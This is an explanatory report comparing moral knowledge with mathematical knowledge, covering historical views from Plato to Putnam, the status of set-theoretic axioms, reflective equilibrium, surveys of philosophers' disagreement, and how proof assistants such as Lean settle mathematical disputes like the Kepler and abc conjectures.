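# Mathematics as a model for moral knowledge, and what it implies for AI

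## What it means to compare moral knowledge with mathematical knowledge

Philosophers have compared knowing what is right with knowing mathematics for about 2,400 years. The comparison belongs to metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true, and how anyone could know them. Some writers use it to defend moral truth, arguing that morality is no stranger than arithmetic, while others use it to argue against moral truth, because arithmetic has proofs and wide agreement and morality seems to have neither.

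That one plus one equals two and that burning babies for fun is wrong both seem knowable by reflection alone. Nobody runs an experiment to establish either claim, and it is hard to imagine one that would overturn them. Clarke-Doane (2014), in *Moral Epistemology*, uses both examples but warns against relying on them, since very little follows from such safe claims. The mathematician Edward Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor, but his arithmetic is still compatible with 1 + 1 = 2. Similarly, someone who condemns burning babies may hold almost any view about war or taxation. For the comparison to matter, it has to hold for less obvious claims too.

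### Four claims in one comparison

Someone who says that morality is like mathematics may mean any of these:

- We know both a priori, which is to say that reflection justifies our beliefs and observation does not.
- We reach both by proof from axioms.
- Both concern objective facts.
- A procedure can compute the answers in both.

The a priori claim is the most modest. Clarke-Doane quotes the philosopher Sarah McGrath (2010), who notes that we do not design crucial experiments to find out what people ought to do. Moral judgment does depend on observation in one way, since only observation can show that David hit his friend. But we seem to need no observation to judge that if an act is one of hitting a friend, then it is wrong. Pure mathematics consists of claims that we seem to reach in the same way.

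An axiom is a statement that we take as a starting point for deriving others. A formal system is a language with axioms and rules of inference, precise enough that a machine can check whether a text is a proof. For example, a small formal system for addition has two axioms, where S(n) is the number after n: (A) n + 0 = n, and (B) n + S(m) = S(n + m). If we write 1 for S(0) and 2 for S(1), the proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three lines.

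1. 1 + 1 = S(1 + 0), by axiom B, since the second 1 is S(0).
2. 1 + 0 = 1, by axiom A.
3. 1 + 1 = S(1) = 2, by putting line 2 into line 1.

A machine can check each line of a formal proof by comparing strings of symbols, which requires no understanding of numbers. The proof shows only that if the axioms are true, the last line is also true.

Ethics can have proofs in the sense of deductions from axioms. If we take as an axiom that causing agony for one's own amusement is wrong, and add that burning a baby for fun causes agony for one's own amusement, it follows that burning a baby for fun is wrong. Clarke-Doane points out that anyone can call a set of moral statements axioms and deduce things from them, so the claim that ethics can have proofs is trivially true on this weak reading. On the reading that people care about, the axioms must have some standing of their own, so that deducing a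 statement from them shows that it is true.

None of the four claims guarantees the others. Engineers prove results from laws of physics that rest on measurement, so proof does not require a priori knowledge. A program can check whether a chess move is legal even though people made up the rules, so a procedure can compute answers without there being facts independent of us. And someone can think that every question in a subject has a right answer while doubting that any procedure can find them all.

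### Realism and objectivity

The claim about objective facts is also ambiguous. Mathematical realism is the view that some mathematical claims, taken at face value, are true independently of what anyone thinks. Moral realism is the same view about moral claims. Antirealists reject these views in several ways. Error theorists take the claims at face value but hold that nothing in the world corresponds to them, which is Hartry Field's position on mathematics. Non-cognitivists about ethics hold that moral sentences express attitudes or guide conduct and do not describe anything. Other antirealists accept that there are moral truths but hold that these depend on human minds.

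In this report, a question is objective if it has one right answer, so two people who answer it differently cannot both be right.

Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Précis of Morality and Mathematics*, a summary of his book, argues that realism and objectivity, which philosophers widely treat as one idea, are distinct and in tension. His model of realism without objectivity is Euclid's Parallel Postulate, which in its usual modern form says that through a point off a given line there runs exactly one line that never meets it. The postulate is true in Euclidean geometry and false in hyperbolic geometry, where many such lines pass through the point. There is one right answer about whether it is true of physical space. But a realist who believes that both geometries describe something real can hold that the postulate has no single right answer as pure mathematics, because the person who affirms it and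 the person who denies it are each right about a different structure.

Clarke-Doane finds the reverse in practical questions, meaning questions about what to do. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who need it. Even if the doctors learned that there are many systems of morality, each a true description of its own kind of "ought", they would still have to choose who gets the ventilator. A practical question needs a single answer however many facts there are, and on his account this is because it is not a question of fact. That explanation is contentious. Franklin (2021), in *‘Let no-one ignorant of geometry…’*, defends unique right answers in both mathematics and ethics, and a realist of his kind would say that there is one true morality and that the doctors should use it to decide. But that reply combines two theses, that there are moral facts and that they rule out rival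 answers, and each needs its own argument.

### From Plato to Putnam

The comparison comes from Plato. In the *Meno*, Socrates questions an enslaved boy over a drawing until the boy grasps a truth about squares. A little later, at 86e–87b, he proposes using a method that geometers apply to hard problems, adopting a hypothesis and seeing what follows, to investigate whether virtue can be taught. In Book VII of the *Republic*, he makes the larger claim that advanced mathematics "tends to facilitate the apprehension of the idea of good".

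Franklin explains why Plato thought so. Geometers draw rough squares but reason about the perfect square, which nobody can see. No measurement of a drawing could reveal that the diagonal and the side of a square have no common measure. Franklin finds the same gap in ethics, where we can measure how people have divided some goods but can only grasp by thought what a just division would be. On his reading, Plato was interested in training the mind to look past appearances, not in theorems and axioms. Plato therefore supports the a priori claim and realism, but hardly supports the proof claim. Franklin also concedes that Plato's Good is odd by modern standards, since it is close to ratio or musical harmony and lacks both the equality of persons and benevolence.

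By the seventeenth century, some philosophers had come to hope that moral claims could be proved like mathematical ones. Franklin (2004), in *On the Parallel Between Mathematics and Morals*, quotes Thomas Hobbes's wish that people knew the nature of human actions as distinctly as geometers know figures, in which case avarice and ambition "would presently faint and languish". John Locke went further and expected the measures of right and wrong to follow "from self-evident propositions, by necessary consequences, as incontestible as those in mathematics" (*An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding, Volume 2*, Project Gutenberg). His example was "Where there is no property there is no injustice". Because he defined property as a right to something and injustice as the violation of that right, Locke held that he knew this as certainly as he knew that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles.

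UC Davis' *Notes on Hume’s Treatise* explain why Locke was confident that morality could be demonstrated like mathematics: the mind puts moral ideas together itself, so it can know completely what is in them. Locke thought that no one could know hemlock or gold in that way. One obstacle he saw was that a diagram stays the same while one reasons about it, whereas a moral word may stand for different ideas in different people, or in one person on different days. He compared the result to a proof about a heptagon in which the geometer has left out an angle. His remedy was strict definition, and he briefly raised the idea of moral calculation by suggesting that "algebra, or something of that kind" might later help. He also saw the desire for esteem, riches and power as an obstacle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke’s Moral Philosophy* notes that mathematics and morality were the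 only fields he considered demonstrable in this way, and that he never delivered the promised science of morality, though his friend William Molyneux pressed him for it in letters of 1693.

In the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748; text from Hume Texts Online), David Hume calls Locke's claim that there is no injustice without property "nothing but a more imperfect definition". Defining the terms is enough to establish that claim, whereas Pythagoras's theorem takes a train of reasoning, however exactly one defines "hypotenuse" and "square". Hume concluded that only claims about quantity and number can be demonstrated. That seems too strong today, since a formal system may have axioms about anything, and their consequences may be far from obvious. His objection to Locke still holds, because Locke needed a moral theorem that went beyond its definitions, and neither of his two examples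 does (the other is that no government allows absolute liberty).

Hume Texts Online's *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of the earlier *Treatise of Human Nature*, contains two further arguments. In the first, Hume supposes that morality consists in demonstrable relations, which he limits to resemblance, contrariety, degrees in quality, and proportions in quantity and number. These relations also hold between inanimate objects. A sapling that overtops and kills its parent oak stands in the same relation to it as a murderous child does to a parent, yet nobody blames the sapling. Hume answers the objection that the tree did not choose by saying that choice only causes the relation and does not change it. The argument depends on his list of relations being complete, and he challenges his opponents to name another. The second argument is that moral convictions move people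 to act but reason alone does not, so moral convictions cannot be conclusions of reason. If Hume is right about reason, morality differs from mathematics in a way that no moral proof would remove.

G. E. Moore revived the comparison in *Principia Ethica* (1903) for another purpose, to explain why people make moral mistakes. In a passage quoted in Clarke-Doane's précis, he says it is no surprise that a man adding 5 + 7 + 9 reaches 34 if he starts by making 5 + 7 equal 25. Moore thought moral disagreement may come from similar mistakes early in the reasoning, in which case it casts no more doubt on moral truth than bad addition casts on arithmetic. He admitted that it is far harder in ethics to persuade anyone of the mistake. This difference is important because people can recheck a sum by a method they all accept, and Moore offers no such method for ethics. He claims that ethics has objective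 facts, as arithmetic does, but not that we can find them by computation.

In *Ethics Without Ontology* (2004), Hilary Putnam called the arguments for antirealism in ethics and in mathematics "virtually identical", and complained that philosophers who reject them in mathematics often accept them in ethics. Clarke-Doane says Putnam asserts this parity without arguing for it.

Opponents reject the parity for different reasons. James Rachels (1998), whom Clarke-Doane quotes, wrote that "in mathematics there are proofs" but that moral facts are not accessible by such methods. Moral deductions are also easy to produce, so his point must be that mathematical proofs start from axioms with a special standing and moral arguments do not. Gilbert Harman (1977) argued that scientists rely on mathematical principles to explain what they observe, but never on moral ones. Brian Leiter (2009) thinks persistent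 disagreement about foundations distinguishes moral theory from mathematics, at least in degree.

Clarke-Doane replies to Leiter that although few people argue over mathematical axioms, few have any view about which axioms are true, since most mathematicians work on what follows from what. Those who do have a view are notorious for disagreeing. This is a fair answer about foundations, but mathematicians can still nearly always settle what follows from their axioms, and moral philosophers have nothing as useful to agree on.

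### Companions in guilt

Putnam's complaint is an example of what philosophers call a "companions in guilt" argument. A critic says that moral claims have some suspicious feature and that nothing with this feature can be objectively true. The defender replies that mathematical claims have the same feature and some of them are objectively true, so the feature doesn't rule out objective truth.

Franklin (2004) tests several arguments for relativism by asking whether they would also work against mathematics. One philosopher wrote in 1957 that ultimate ethical principles must be arbitrary, simply because a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. Franklin replies that chains of reasons stop in mathematics too, and denies that the principles of number theory are arbitrary. The biologist E. O. Wilson traced moral intuitions to emotional centres in the brain that evolved by natural selection, and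 some people infer from this that no moral belief could be correct. Franklin compares the brain to a pocket calculator that shows 4 when someone enters 2 + 2. The wiring fully explains how the calculator produces its answer, but the answer is still right because the designers made the wiring follow arithmetic. The example shows that a belief can have causes and also be true, but not that brains resemble calculators in the relevant way, since the calculator's designers already knew how to add. Franklin claims only that the relativist has not ruled out a similar relationship between brains and ethical truths.

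A companions-in-guilt argument can only remove objections to moral realism one at a time. It gives no positive reason to believe that moral realism is true.

A critic can defeat such an argument by denying that mathematics has the suspicious feature, or by pointing to something that redeems mathematics and is missing in ethics. Harman tries the second approach when he appeals to science. So does Roger Crisp, whom Clarke-Doane quotes as suggesting that mathematical practices develop as they do because of the way things are, whereas different human motivations would have produced a different morality. The critic can also narrow the objection so that it applies only to morality, as Hume's point about motivation does. Clarke-Doane grants that moral judgment seems tied to motivation in a way that mathematical judgment is not, but he thinks the case against moral realism built on this tie is problematic.

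A bolder critic accepts the parity and gives up realism about both. Peter Singer once argued something close to this, saying that if mathematics is a system of tautologies, true by the meanings of its words, then it offers no example of substantive knowledge by intuition, and ethics loses its only parallel. Franklin (2021) replies that hardly any philosopher has held this view of mathematics since Frege and Russell found it untenable over a hundred years ago, but he admits that one could in principle use the analogy to support antirealism about both subjects. That position is difficult for many of the people most likely to attack moral realism, because they are naturalists, who believe in the world that science describes, and Clarke-Doane observes that this world is full of mathematics. The physicist Sean Carroll, for instance, holds that fundamentally there is only a vector rotating in an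 abstract mathematical space, which is hard to believe without believing in vectors.

Finally, mathematics may be able to answer one objection in a way that ethics cannot. When people disagree over axioms, a mathematical realist can say that each side is right about a different structure. Telling the doctors with one ventilator that each of them is right about a different morality would not help them decide who gets it. This difference is why Clarke-Doane rejects Putnam's view that moral and mathematical realism must be accepted or rejected together, even though he thinks that doubts about how we could know moral truths count equally against mathematical ones.

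## Where first principles come from in mathematics and in ethics

Rachels's contrast between mathematics and ethics depends on mathematical axioms having a special standing. A common view is that they have it because they are self-evident, so proving a theorem from them shows that it is true. On this view, ethics has no such starting points. Clarke-Doane argues that the view is wrong about mathematics.

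In *Justin Clarke-Doane on Mathematics, Morality, Objectivity, and Reality*, Carroll suggests that every mathematical truth is a conditional of the form "if you accept these axioms, you get these theorems". On this view, the axioms themselves don't have to be true. Clarke-Doane, his interviewee, replies that in logic an ordinary "if … then" sentence is true whenever its first half is false. Suppose nothing satisfies the axioms of arithmetic. Then "if the axioms hold, there are infinitely many primes" is true, but so is "if the axioms hold, there are only finitely many primes". He adds that a stronger reading, on which the theorem follows logically from the axioms, faces a problem from Kurt Gödel's results about what formal systems cannot prove. If he is right, mathematical realists still have to explain why anyone should believe the axioms.

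### Whether the axioms are self-evident

Writers who call axioms self-evident rarely define the term. Clarke-Doane, in *Mathematics and Metaphilosophy*, takes them to mean that understanding an axiom gives a person some justification for believing it, which other evidence could outweigh. He tests the idea on set theory, the theory of collections, because mathematicians can translate the claims of every other branch into claims about sets. The standard axioms are called ZFC, after Ernst Zermelo, Abraham Fraenkel and the Axiom of Choice.

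A few of these axioms are hard to deny, such as the Axiom of Extensionality (sets with the same members are the same set) and the Axiom of Pairing (for any two sets, there is another that contains just those two). But Clarke-Doane points out that these two axioms do not imply that there are any sets. The Axiom of Infinity does, because according to it some set contains 0 and contains n + 1 whenever it contains n. It is a stretch to call the existence of something infinite self-evident.

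Seeming obvious has also been a poor guide. Maddy (1988), in *Believing the Axioms. I*, gives the example of the idea that every property determines a set, which sounds undeniable but leads to a contradiction. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it was not. Maddy also describes how the first list of axioms for set theory came about. In 1904 Zermelo proved that every set can be well-ordered, meaning that its members can be put in an order in which every non-empty subset has a first member. The proof used the Axiom of Choice and caused a furor, so in 1908 he published a list of the assumptions he needed, which he had chosen in order to secure that theorem.

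Bertrand Russell had already described this pattern in a paper he read to the Cambridge Mathematical Club on 9 March 1907. In a passage that Clarke-Doane quotes, he said that we believe the premises of mathematics "because we can see that their consequences are true". The small system for addition in the previous section shows what he meant. Nobody's confidence that 1 + 1 = 2 depends on the axiom n + S(m) = S(n + m). If the axiom had led to 1 + 1 = 3, we would have rejected it. Russell says in *The Philosophical Importance of Mathematical Logic* that self-evidence has degrees, and that a premise may be only probable and may owe even its probability to its true consequences.

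### The Axiom of Replacement

Clarke-Doane's main example is the Axiom of Replacement. According to the axiom, if a rule assigns exactly one thing to each member of a set, those things also form a set. If the set is {1, 2, 3} and the rule is doubling, the axiom gives us {2, 4, 6}.

This is trivial for finite sets, but it matters a great deal for infinite ones. Ordinals number the positions in a sequence, and they continue past the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other natural numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those comes ω + ω. For example, if we list all the even numbers and then all the odd ones, 1 is at position ω, 3 is at position ω + 1, and an item added after the whole list would be at position ω + ω.

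Set theorists usually identify an ordinal with the set of all smaller ordinals. So ω + ω exists only if there is a set that contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, together with ω, ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Zermelo's axioms of 1908 do not guarantee that this set exists. The axiom of Replacement lets us replace each natural number n with ω + n and collect the results into a set. Joining that set to the set of natural numbers gives ω + ω.

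The same move also leads to sets that are much harder to believe in. The symbol ℵ₀ (aleph-zero) stands for the size of the set of natural numbers, ℵ₁ for the next larger infinite size, and so on, with an aleph for every ordinal. Let f(0) be ℵ₀, and let f(n + 1) be the aleph whose index is f(n). Then f(1) is already larger than every aleph with a finite index. Replacing each natural number n by f(n) gives a set, so some ordinal is greater than every f(n).

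Clarke-Doane thinks the existence of ω + ω is arguably self-evident but the axiom of Replacement is not. In his view, Replacement is plausible because it lets us prove things like the existence of ω + ω, much as a law of physics is plausible because it predicts what people observe. Maddy's history largely supports this view. Around 1922, Fraenkel and Thoralf Skolem noticed that Zermelo's axioms did not yield some sets that mathematicians already took for granted, and Skolem proposed Replacement to supply them. The logician George Boolos later said the reason for adopting it was that it has "many desirable consequences and (apparently) no undesirable ones".

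For a long time all those consequences lay inside set theory. Then in 1975 Donald Martin used Replacement to prove a theorem about infinite games. Two players take turns choosing numbers forever, and one of them wins if the resulting sequence belongs to a set fixed in advance. Martin proved that one of the players has a winning strategy whenever the set is Borel, meaning that it can be built up from simple open sets by a few basic operations. Harvey Friedman had already shown that any proof would need Replacement. An axiom that produces enormous sets therefore has consequences for fairly simple sets of real numbers.

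Maddy reports that some set theorists also defend Replacement with a rule of thumb they call limitation of size. Paradoxes seem to arise from collections that are too large, and Replacement looks safe because the set it produces has no more members than the set it starts from. This is a reason to believe the axiom apart from its consequences, but the rule is far from self-evident, since it is vague and mathematicians worked it out while avoiding paradoxes.

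### Reflective equilibrium

If mathematicians accept axioms partly for their consequences, and sometimes reject supposed consequences because of the axioms, then their method looks like one that is familiar from ethics. Philosophers call it reflective equilibrium. Nelson Goodman and John Rawls championed it in the twentieth century, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Start with particular judgments that seem plausible.
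2. Look for general principles that systematize them.
3. Work out what else follows from the principles.
4. Where a consequence conflicts with a judgment, revise the principle or give up the judgment, whichever leaves the better overall fit.
5. Repeat until the principles and the judgments no longer conflict.

Rawls stressed that any judgment, general or particular, can be revised. Proof can show that a principle and a judgment conflict, but not which of them to revise.

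Suppose a mathematician is convinced that ω + ω exists. Zermelo's axioms account for most of what she believes about sets but do not prove that ω + ω exists, so she adds Replacement. She then finds that Replacement also implies the existence of an ordinal greater than all of f(0), f(1), f(2), …, although she had assumed that nothing so large exists. She can accept the huge ordinal, as anyone who accepts ZFC must, or she can drop Replacement and add only the claim that ω + ω exists, but then she can no longer prove Martin's theorem.

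People have made different choices here. Boolos wrote that one of the huge sets Replacement implies "probably doesn't exist". W. V. Quine accepted uncountable infinities only as far as the simplest systems for more useful mathematics required them, and called the rest "mathematical recreation".

In one moral case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In a 2020 survey of around 2,000 philosophers (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*), 63% would switch the trolley and 13% would not (PhilPeople, *Survey Results*). Someone who agrees with the majority might adopt the principle that we should do whatever saves the most lives. That principle implies that we should push a man off a footbridge into the trolley's path if that is the only way to stop it. In the same survey, 22% accepted that conclusion and 56%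 rejected it.

Someone who rejects pushing the man off the footbridge has to change the principle that allows it. She might add that we may never use a person as a means of saving others, since the man's body would stop the trolley, whereas the person on the side track plays no part in saving the five. But the new principle also forbids taking a drop of blood from an unwilling stranger to save five lives, and she may think that taking it would be fine. She can then limit the principle to serious harms, or keep it and change her mind about the blood. If she finds no reasonable-seeming principle that allows flipping the switch but forbids pushing the man, she may conclude that pushing is right after all.

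These two processes are clearly similar. Gödel and Russell preferred to compare the method in mathematics with physics, treating plausible theorems like observations, but Clarke-Doane doubts the comparison. Physicists who reject dark matter and amend the law of gravity instead are trying to explain the same data as their opponents. People who disagree about the foundations of mathematics often disagree about the data too, such as whether a consequence of an axiom is absurd or welcome. In this respect mathematics seems closer to ethics than to physics. Neither comparison explains how our starting judgments could match independent facts. This problem, known as the reliability challenge, needs separate treatment.

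### Dissent within mathematics

A defender of the contrast can retreat from the axioms to the starting judgments, but cannot literally claim that everyone who understands these judgments in mathematics accepts them. Hartry Field understands set theory as well as anyone, but as an error theorist he denies that ω + ω exists. Timothy Williamson has argued that almost any claim has some opponent who fully understands it but rejects it because of other philosophical commitments. So Clarke-Doane sets the error theorists aside and looks for mathematicians and logicians who believe in mathematical truth but reject standard parts of mathematics.

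One of his examples is Boolos on the Axiom of Power Set, according to which every set has a power set, the set of all its subsets. The power set of {a, b}, for example, contains {a, b}, {a}, {b} and the empty set. Boolos found the axiom clear and did not claim that it is false. But he did not think it unreasonable to believe that some set has no power set, and he denied that we are compelled to accept the axiom.

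Hermann Weyl called the least upper bound principle, on which calculus depends, false "on any interpretation". The principle is that if some number is at least as large as every member of a non-empty set of real numbers, then there is a smallest such number. For example, the numbers whose square is less than 2 have many upper bounds, such as 2 and 1.5, and the least of them is √2. One source of doubt is predicativism, the doctrine that it makes no sense to define a thing by reference to a set that it belongs to. We define a least upper bound in this way, as the smallest member of the set of upper bounds.

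Edward Nelson doubted even arithmetic, and Clarke-Doane also traces his doubts to predicativism. Nelson rejected the axiom that every natural number has a successor. He also rejected mathematical induction, the axiom that if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it. Friedman has met people who question whether 2¹⁰⁰ exists.

Much of this dissent comes from philosophy, as Clarke-Doane admits. But so does much moral dissent, since people's views about God or the meaning of moral words affect what they think is right. The defender also cannot easily say that everyone finds the standard claims plausible, even people who reject them on philosophical grounds. *Mathematical and moral disagreement* (Jonas 2019) describes a dispute over the Axiom of Regularity, which rules out sets that contain themselves. Boolos found such sets "pathological", while Peter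 Aczel objected that the axiom excludes exciting new ideas. These are conflicting intuitions about what sets are. A defender could still say that everyone *ought* to find the mathematical claims plausible, but that assumes the privileged status the argument was supposed to establish.

### Two ways for disagreement to be widespread

Almost any subject has a few dissenters, so critics usually make the more careful claim that disagreement is widespread in ethics and rare in mathematics. Clarke-Doane replies that "widespread" has two meanings. It can mean that, for many kinds of claim in a field, at least two people disagree about it. (He counts kinds of claim because anyone who disagrees about a claim also disagrees about its negation, the negation of that, and so on forever.) It can also mean that many pairs of people disagree about at least one claim in the field.

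Mathematical disagreement covers many propositions, including ones about sets, real numbers and natural numbers. John Bell and Geoffrey Hellman compare disputes over foundations to "religious, schismatic controversy". But few people seem to take part, since most have never argued about an axiom. Clarke-Doane answers that we should consider only people who hold a view, and ask what proportion of them disagree. Suppose that only a hundred people understand some claim and forty of them reject it. It would be odd to call this claim more self-evident than one which everybody understands and 40% reject, merely because fewer people are involved. This is why his reply to Leiter relied on the few mathematicians who have a view about the axioms.

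The 2020 survey shows how much comparisons of disagreement in mathematics and ethics depend on whom we count. One question was whether the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers, has a definite truth value. Only 478 philosophers answered, while 632 skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. Of those who answered, 38% leaned towards yes and 29% towards no. Another question was whether abortion in the first trimester is permissible. On that one, 1,122 answered and just 58 did not, and 82% of those who answered said yes. So in this case the philosophers who had a view were much more divided over the mathematical question than over the moral one.

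Clarke-Doane counts only mathematicians who have considered whether an axiom is true. That is fair as a point about self-evidence, but it may bias the count. An axiom could be so convincing that most mathematicians never ask whether it is true, and he would leave all of them out. The people he does count may have taken up the foundations of mathematics because they found them doubtful. On the other hand, using an axiom is weak evidence of believing it. Maddy notes that the French analysts René Baire, Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue unwittingly relied on the Axiom of Choice while being its severest critics. A good survey of mathematicians would help, but Clarke-Doane offers only the testimony of people who work on foundations.

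Moral realism has more support among philosophers than Platonism about abstract objects. In the 2020 survey, 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26% towards anti-realism. On abstract objects, which include numbers and sets if these exist, 38% favoured Platonism, the view that there are such objects, and 42% favoured nominalism, the view that there are none. This is only a rough comparison of moral and mathematical realism, because abstract objects may also include properties and propositions, and some philosophers who reject abstract objects still want to call mathematics true in some sense. Clarke-Doane guessed in the interview with Carroll that naturalists tend to be realists about mathematics and antirealists about morality. The survey figures don't rule this out, because they don't separate naturalists from other philosophers.

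### What the critics can still say

Mathematicians still agree with one another more than moral philosophers do. Alex Rosenberg, quoted in Leiter Reports (2015), points out that mathematicians all agree that they know a large number of truths with certainty, while many moral disagreements seem impossible to resolve, even among experts. Jonas insists that mathematicians disagree about fundamental questions, but also says that classical logic dominates their practice and that the ZF axioms are now standard. In the survey, philosophers split almost evenly among the three main ethical theories: 32% leaned towards deontology, which centres on duties, 31% towards consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, and 37% towards virtue ethics.

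Mathematicians can also leave most foundational disputes unresolved and keep working. According to Jonas, the questions that ZFC leaves open are almost all about the structure of uncountable sets, which an engineer never needs to think about. But some disputes do affect mathematical results. In 1930 Bartel van der Waerden published an influential algebra textbook that relied on the Axiom of Choice, which the other axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute. His Dutch colleagues persuaded him to drop the axiom from the second edition of 1937, and he had to remove a good deal of algebra as well. Other algebraists protested so strongly that he restored both in the third edition of 1950.

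Moral disagreement cannot be set aside in the same way, because it affects everyday choices such as what to eat. In the survey, 48% thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products, 26% ruled out only meat, and 18% ruled out both. Some of this disagreement may be about facts. Two people who disagree about eating fish may really disagree about whether fish are conscious, which 65% of the philosophers accepted and 15% denied. Jonas excludes such cases, counting a disagreement as fundamental only if it would persist between equally competent people in ideal conditions. It is hard to say how many everyday moral disputes would meet that standard.

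Clarke-Doane also replies that moral disagreement tends to follow people's personal and religious commitments, so a moral realist can attribute much of it to bias. On this view, disagreement over axioms should worry us more, because it occurs among careful people with nothing to gain. The bias explanation is plausible for abortion, but less so for the footbridge case, where hardly anyone has a personal stake and philosophers still disagree.

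Clarke-Doane's replies succeed against the claim that mathematics rests on self-evident axioms and ethics on nothing comparable. They are weaker against the claim that mathematicians agree on far more than moral philosophers do. Reflective equilibrium relies on starting judgments to rule theories out, and someone choosing between set theories can start with a huge body of arithmetic, algebra and calculus that nearly everyone wants to keep. The moral claims that nearly everyone accepts, such as that it is wrong to burn babies for fun, are compatible with deontology, consequentialism and virtue ethics. A moral philosopher can therefore use the same method as a mathematician and still have much less reason to expect others who use it carefully to reach the same principles.

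## Checking an argument in mathematics and in ethics

If two people use reflective equilibrium carefully and arrive at different moral principles, they have no agreed test that would show which of them went wrong. Mathematicians do have such a test for proofs. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the online forum LessWrong, based an argument on this difference in *Morality Isn’t Logical* (2012). It goes roughly like this:

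1. Every system of logic has a concept of proof and a method for telling, with high certainty, whether an argument is a proof.
2. If the system is consistent, a checked proof settles its conclusion, because no other proof can establish the opposite.
3. Moral reasoning has no such method, and people constantly make moral arguments that other moral arguments reverse or call into question.
4. So moral reasoning plausibly lacks the good properties of a well-built logic. For all we know, someone who met the same arguments in a different order, or in a different mood, would accept an entirely different set of conclusions.

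Dai concludes that moral reasoning does not resemble logical reasoning, and that a person thinking about fairness may just be taking a "random walk" from one conclusion to the next.

The second premise follows from the definition of consistency, since a system that proves both a statement and its negation is inconsistent. Nobody can be completely certain that a strong system like ZFC is consistent, but Dai's argument requires only that we have good reason to think many systems are.

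The trolley cases illustrate the third premise. One person argues that diverting the trolley is permissible, that pushing the man off the footbridge is morally no different, and therefore that pushing is permissible. Another argues that pushing is wrong, that diverting is morally no different, and therefore that diverting is wrong. Both arguments are valid, and a machine could confirm that each conclusion follows from its premises. Ethical arguments can therefore be tested for validity, but ethics has no agreed way to decide which of two valid arguments has the false premise.

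### What a proof assistant does

Mathematicians usually write proofs in ordinary language, skip steps that seem obvious and rely on referees to catch mistakes. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a resulting "trust bottleneck". No researcher can verify every result she needs, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust.

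A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The most popular one is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft in 2013. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* explains that Lean has a large component and a small one. The larger one, the elaborator, translates what the user writes, including any shortcuts, into a minimal formal language. The smaller one, the kernel, then checks the translation step by step.

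Lean's definition of addition amounts to the two addition axioms from the first section. If the user claims that 1 + 1 = 2, the kernel uses these axioms to reduce 1 + 1 to S(1), the number after 1. Since 2 stands for S(1), the kernel accepts the proof. If the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, the kernel would get S(1) on one side and S(S(1)) on the other, and reject the proof.

In longer proofs, most steps apply an earlier theorem. A step might use the theorem that if a prime divides the product of two numbers, it divides at least one of them. The kernel checks that the user has supplied proofs that the number is prime and that it divides the product. It also checks that the theorem's conclusion is exactly the statement the user needs at that step. If anything is missing, the kernel rejects the step, however obvious it looks to a reader.

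### Disputes that a formal proof can end

In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on the proof and said they were "99%" sure it was correct. The debate continued, and Hales decided that only a machine could settle it. In January 2003 he announced a project to formalise the proof, and he finished it in August 2014, using proof assistants older than Lean.

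For a while this dispute looked like one in ethics, because experts had studied a long argument for years and still could not give a definite verdict. But they knew what would remove the doubt, and once Hales had done it, little disagreement remained.

Formal checking can even produce agreement about a proof before people have understood it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code, too much for any human to take in. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later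 the Lean community and the maintainers of its mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct. They used several independent checkers because a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

A checker can't determine whether the formal statement means what people think it means. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about any proof claimed to be verified in Lean: whether the statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. Software can help with the last three, but the first requires someone who understands the mathematics. In October 2026, a team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean proof OpenAI had released for the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, did not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach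 to mathematics does not add up* (2026) adds that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem.

Checking a proof is also different from accepting it into mathematics. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

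### The abc conjecture

The dispute over the abc conjecture shows what happens when nobody can produce a formal proof. The conjecture is about whole numbers a, b and c that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. It is, roughly, that c is rarely much larger than the product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c. For 5 + 27 = 32, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, and their product is 30, so c is slightly larger.

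In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University released a 600-page proof based on his own inter-universal Teichmüller theory. It baffled most people who tried to check it. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix said it had a flaw, which Stix reportedly called a "serious, unfixable gap". Two years later, according to The Japan Times' *Genius triumphs*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute accepted the proof, and Scholze said his position was "unchanged". Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia, pointed out in *Latest on abc* that Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor. Kirti Joshi's *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy* (2025) argues that a theorem behind Mochizuki's work fails to supply structures the theory needs, and presents the theory as a special case of Joshi's.

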